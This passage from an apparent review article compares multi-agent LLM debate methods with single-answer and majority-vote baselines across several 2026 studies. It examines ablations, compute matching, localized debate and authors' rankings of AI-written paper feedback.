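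Without progressive retrieval, the judges agreed more often. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.599, compared with 0.468 for the full system. The paper interprets this as an "epistemic bubble" in which the judges confidently converge on wrong answers. But removing self-assessment raised kappa almost as much, to 0.591, and the system got only one more claim wrong, so greater agreement is not a reliable sign of a bubble.

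With one judge instead of three, the system judged four fewer claims correctly. Removing the swap lost five, but it also removed the entire second debate and its searches, so the result is weak evidence on whether arguing the opposite side helps. Self-assessment mainly saved money, by cutting rounds by 23% and tokens by 15%. The reported figures of 29% and 17% were calculated from the wrong baseline.

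The best and worst runs of the same system differed by 16 points, more than twice the effect of any ablation. Each ablation has only one score, so the ranking of the components could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Chowdhury and colleagues also ran PROClaim on 100 other health claims (72.0%) and 60 Wikipedia claims (78.3%), but without a single-model baseline.

### Several designs under the same conditions

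Complaints about weak baselines predate PROClaim. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Smit and others, among other work, to support the claim that unstructured debates tend to converge too early. Later critics tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models and found that none reliably beat simple single-agent methods such as step-by-step reasoning. They attributed the field's more favourable results partly to inconsistent baselines and to papers that seldom used the same tests.

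One answer to this criticism is that the debaters had the wrong goals. Chen and colleagues' collaborative debates beat the better single model in three of four pairings. Each debater still had an answer to defend, but the prompt defined the job as "collaborative truth-seeking" and warned of penalties for repetition and unsupported claims.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, responded with a common test. They ran three published debate designs and three baselines on 13 datasets, using 500 questions from most of them and the same model for every method in a comparison. These are the averages over seven text datasets, in percent:

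| Model | One direct answer | Vote over five answers | Debate among peers | Diverse-method debate | Adversarial debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 59.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 64.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 64.9 | 60.1 |

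Du and colleagues designed debate among peers, and Liang and colleagues designed the adversarial version. In the diverse-method version, each agent must use a different method of reasoning, such as writing a program.

Peer debate beat the vote by 0.5 to 1.3 points with four of the five models, but it also used more computation. Three agents debating over two rounds make six calls, but they use as many tokens as about nine separate samples if prompts and answers are equally long. A vote over nine answers might therefore have scored as well as the debate.

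The adversarial design scored below a single direct answer with every model. On competition mathematics, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 75.0% to 40.6% but left Qwen2.5-14B's almost unchanged. Small models may be unable to manage the roles, or the judge may fail to extract a usable answer. The result covers only one design with weak models, and it doesn't isolate the judge's effect because the debaters' instructions changed too.

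Debate looked better on questions with images. The diverse-method version scored 0.1 to 6.0 points higher than a single direct answer with all five models tested. It also beat the vote each time, but the vote combined step-by-step answers, and reasoning step by step badly hurt performance on some image tests. On questions about pathology slides, GPT-4o-mini scored 39.6% when it answered directly, 14.4% step by step and 18.0% with the vote. A vote over direct answers would have been a fairer comparison.

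Li and colleagues probably made a typing error in reporting that peer debate raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on visual puzzles from 40.2% to 54.2%. The average they give for that row fits a final score of 45.2%.

They also found that adding agents helped more than adding rounds, although the trend was uneven. On competition mathematics with Llama, a debate among five agents scored 57.0% and the vote over five separate answers scored 56.8%, so most of the benefit of a larger group seems to come from having more answers to count. Debates that mixed different models usually scored between the worst and the best single-model teams, often close to the best, so mixing is useful mainly when the best model isn't known.

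Li and colleagues read 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. In 65, the agents had reinforced each other's mistakes. In 17, a right answer appeared in the debate but the final step missed it. A better judge could have picked the right answer in those 17, and perhaps in some debates where an agent gave up a right answer under pressure, but in most of the debates it would have had little correct material to choose from.

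### Ten calls each

In the *MADIAVE* experiments, GPT-4o agents inferred product details, such as the shape of a pendant, from a picture and title. These experiments come closest to giving debate and majority voting the same resources. The five-round debate and the vote each took ten model calls. On 1,610 examples, the reported scores are 87.9% for debate, 86.7% for the vote and 85.7% for a single answer.

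The debate figure matches what you get by taking the best round separately for each of five product categories, not the score after five rounds of debate. Another table gives the five-round score as 86.83%. The vote scored 86.69%, so the real lead is about two products out of 1,610. Five agents debating for two rounds, which also takes ten calls, scored 86.15%, below the vote.

A shorter debate, in which two agents each answered once and revised once, scored 87.42% with only four calls and averaged 87.52% over three repeats. This is almost a point above the ten-call vote. The advantage is plausible but not certain, because repeated runs typically varied by about 0.4 points and *MADIAVE* reports only one run of the vote. The revision roughly doubled the response time, from 3.7 to 8.0 seconds.

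The largest gains were on attributes that were hard for the model. When GPT-4o debated itself, its F1 score for "size" rose from about 27% to 54% after four rounds. The same procedure lowered Llama's score slightly, from 40% to 38%, and Phi-3.5's score from 38% to 14%. Phi-3.5 was the weakest model tested.

### Debating only the first disagreement

Agents that reach different answers may agree on most of the steps. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reasoning Diverges*, therefore limited the debate to the first step on which they differ. They tested the method, called localized debate, on questions that require combining several facts:

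1. Three copies of a model write separate solutions, and an extractor turns each solution into a list of single claims.
2. If the final answers agree, the process stops. Otherwise, a localizer finds the earliest conflict between the lists.
3. The agents debate only the steps up to that conflict, for one round.
4. A resolver proposes a replacement claim with supporting quotations. A guard accepts it only if it keeps to the question's subject and relation and every quotation appears word for word in the supplied text.
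5. The agents solve the question again from the accepted claim. If the guard rejects the proposal, a majority vote decides.

In one case, three agents had to name the paternal grandfather of the 2nd Earl of Arran. All three correctly identified his father and grandfather, but two continued up the family tree and answered with a more distant ancestor. A vote would have given the wrong answer. When the agents debated only the final step, the two that were wrong corrected themselves.

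Averaging the results for ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters over four tests gives these scores:

| Method | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, step by step | 73.7% | 1 |
| Vote over three answers | 74.4% | 3 |
| Ordinary debate, stopping when agents agree | 75.4% | 3 to 9 |
| Ordinary debate, always three rounds | 74.0% | 9 |
| Adversarial debate with a judge | 59.4% | varies |
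| Localized debate | 78.5% | not reported |

Localized debate had the highest average score with every model, 1.3 to 6.5 points ahead of the strongest alternative. All methods received the same text, so better documents can't explain the lead.

Extra computation might explain the system's advantage over the vote. Judging by the steps, the system makes at least a dozen calls for a question with a single conflict, while the vote gets three. Gao and colleagues also switched off the reasoning mode of the newer Qwen models, so a single agent couldn't use extra tokens to reason. A vote with the same amount of computation, or one agent allowed to reason at length, would be a harder test.

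It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from localizing the conflict, because Gao and colleagues did not test the same guard in a debate over complete solutions. They did test the guard on questions where it had rejected at least one proposal. Accuracy was 56.0% with the guard and 48.4% when the system accepted every proposal. Accepting an unsupported correction can therefore do more harm than falling back on a vote.

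The two versions of ordinary debate differ only in when they stop, and the one that stops once the agents agree scored higher with all ten models. Further discussion seems to have made answers slightly worse, as in the studies of problem drift.

The adversarial design again did very badly. With Gemma3-12B, it scored 39.8% on yes-or-no questions, while the same model alone scored 95.8%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the judge may often have failed to give a usable answer.

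### When the output is advice

Advice has no answer key, so researchers have to ask whether people find it useful. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) asked the researchers behind 44 meta-analyses in economics (papers that combine the results of earlier studies) to rank three AI reports on their own paper. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model, and the other two came from debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. They registered their plan in advance, hid which system had written each report, and held all three reports to the same length and template.

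On average, the authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above one debate tool (95% interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above the other, paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95), which had used about thirty times as many tokens as the single pass. The common length limit keeps reports from ranking higher just because they are longer, though it may also have forced the debate tools to leave out some of what they found.

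This is strong evidence, since the researchers had reason to hope for the opposite result, but the conclusion is narrow. It covers only perceived usefulness, for finished papers in one field, and an author may like a report that misses a serious error.

The rankings depended heavily on the evaluator. Gemini, the AI judge whose model family had written none of the reports, would have ranked paper-workshop first. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always put the real journal referee's report last, while authors who remembered that report usually put it first. A developer who relied on an AI judge might have chosen the more expensive tool, believing it was better.

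Debate did better in a study that used a different measure. In *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), reviewer agents propose weaknesses in a paper and author agents dispute them. The system then ranks the surviving criticisms by severity. On two benchmarks, it produced more valid and more specific criticisms than existing methods. Both results can be true, because debate may remove bad criticisms without making the report more useful to the author.

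### What each comparison held equal

| Study | Same model | Same evidence | Same number of calls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | No, the court mixes several | No, 67.5 items against 19.3 | No | One GPT-5-mini call ahead by 4.2 points |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, about six against five | Peer debate between 0.2 points behind the vote and 1.3 ahead, on text |
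| *MADIAVE* | Yes | Yes | Yes, ten each | Five-round debate ahead of the vote by 0.1 points |
| Gao and colleagues, ordinary debate | Yes | Yes | No, nine against three | Debate behind the vote by 0.4 points |
| Gao and colleagues, localized debate | Yes | Yes | No, unreported against three | Localized debate ahead of the vote by 4.1 points |
| Havranek and Irsova | Unclear | Yes, the same paper | No, up to thirty times the tokens | Single pass ranked higher |

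In *MADIAVE*, matching the number of calls probably came close to matching the compute. By the earlier formula for reading, the five-round debate uses as much compute as 14 separate samples if prompts and answers are equally long, but close to 10 if the prompt is much longer. Its prompts contain a picture and its answers are about 100 tokens long, so the true figure is probably near 10. In PROClaim, every round adds evidence and arguments for the agents to read, and each of the three judges then receives the record of both debates.
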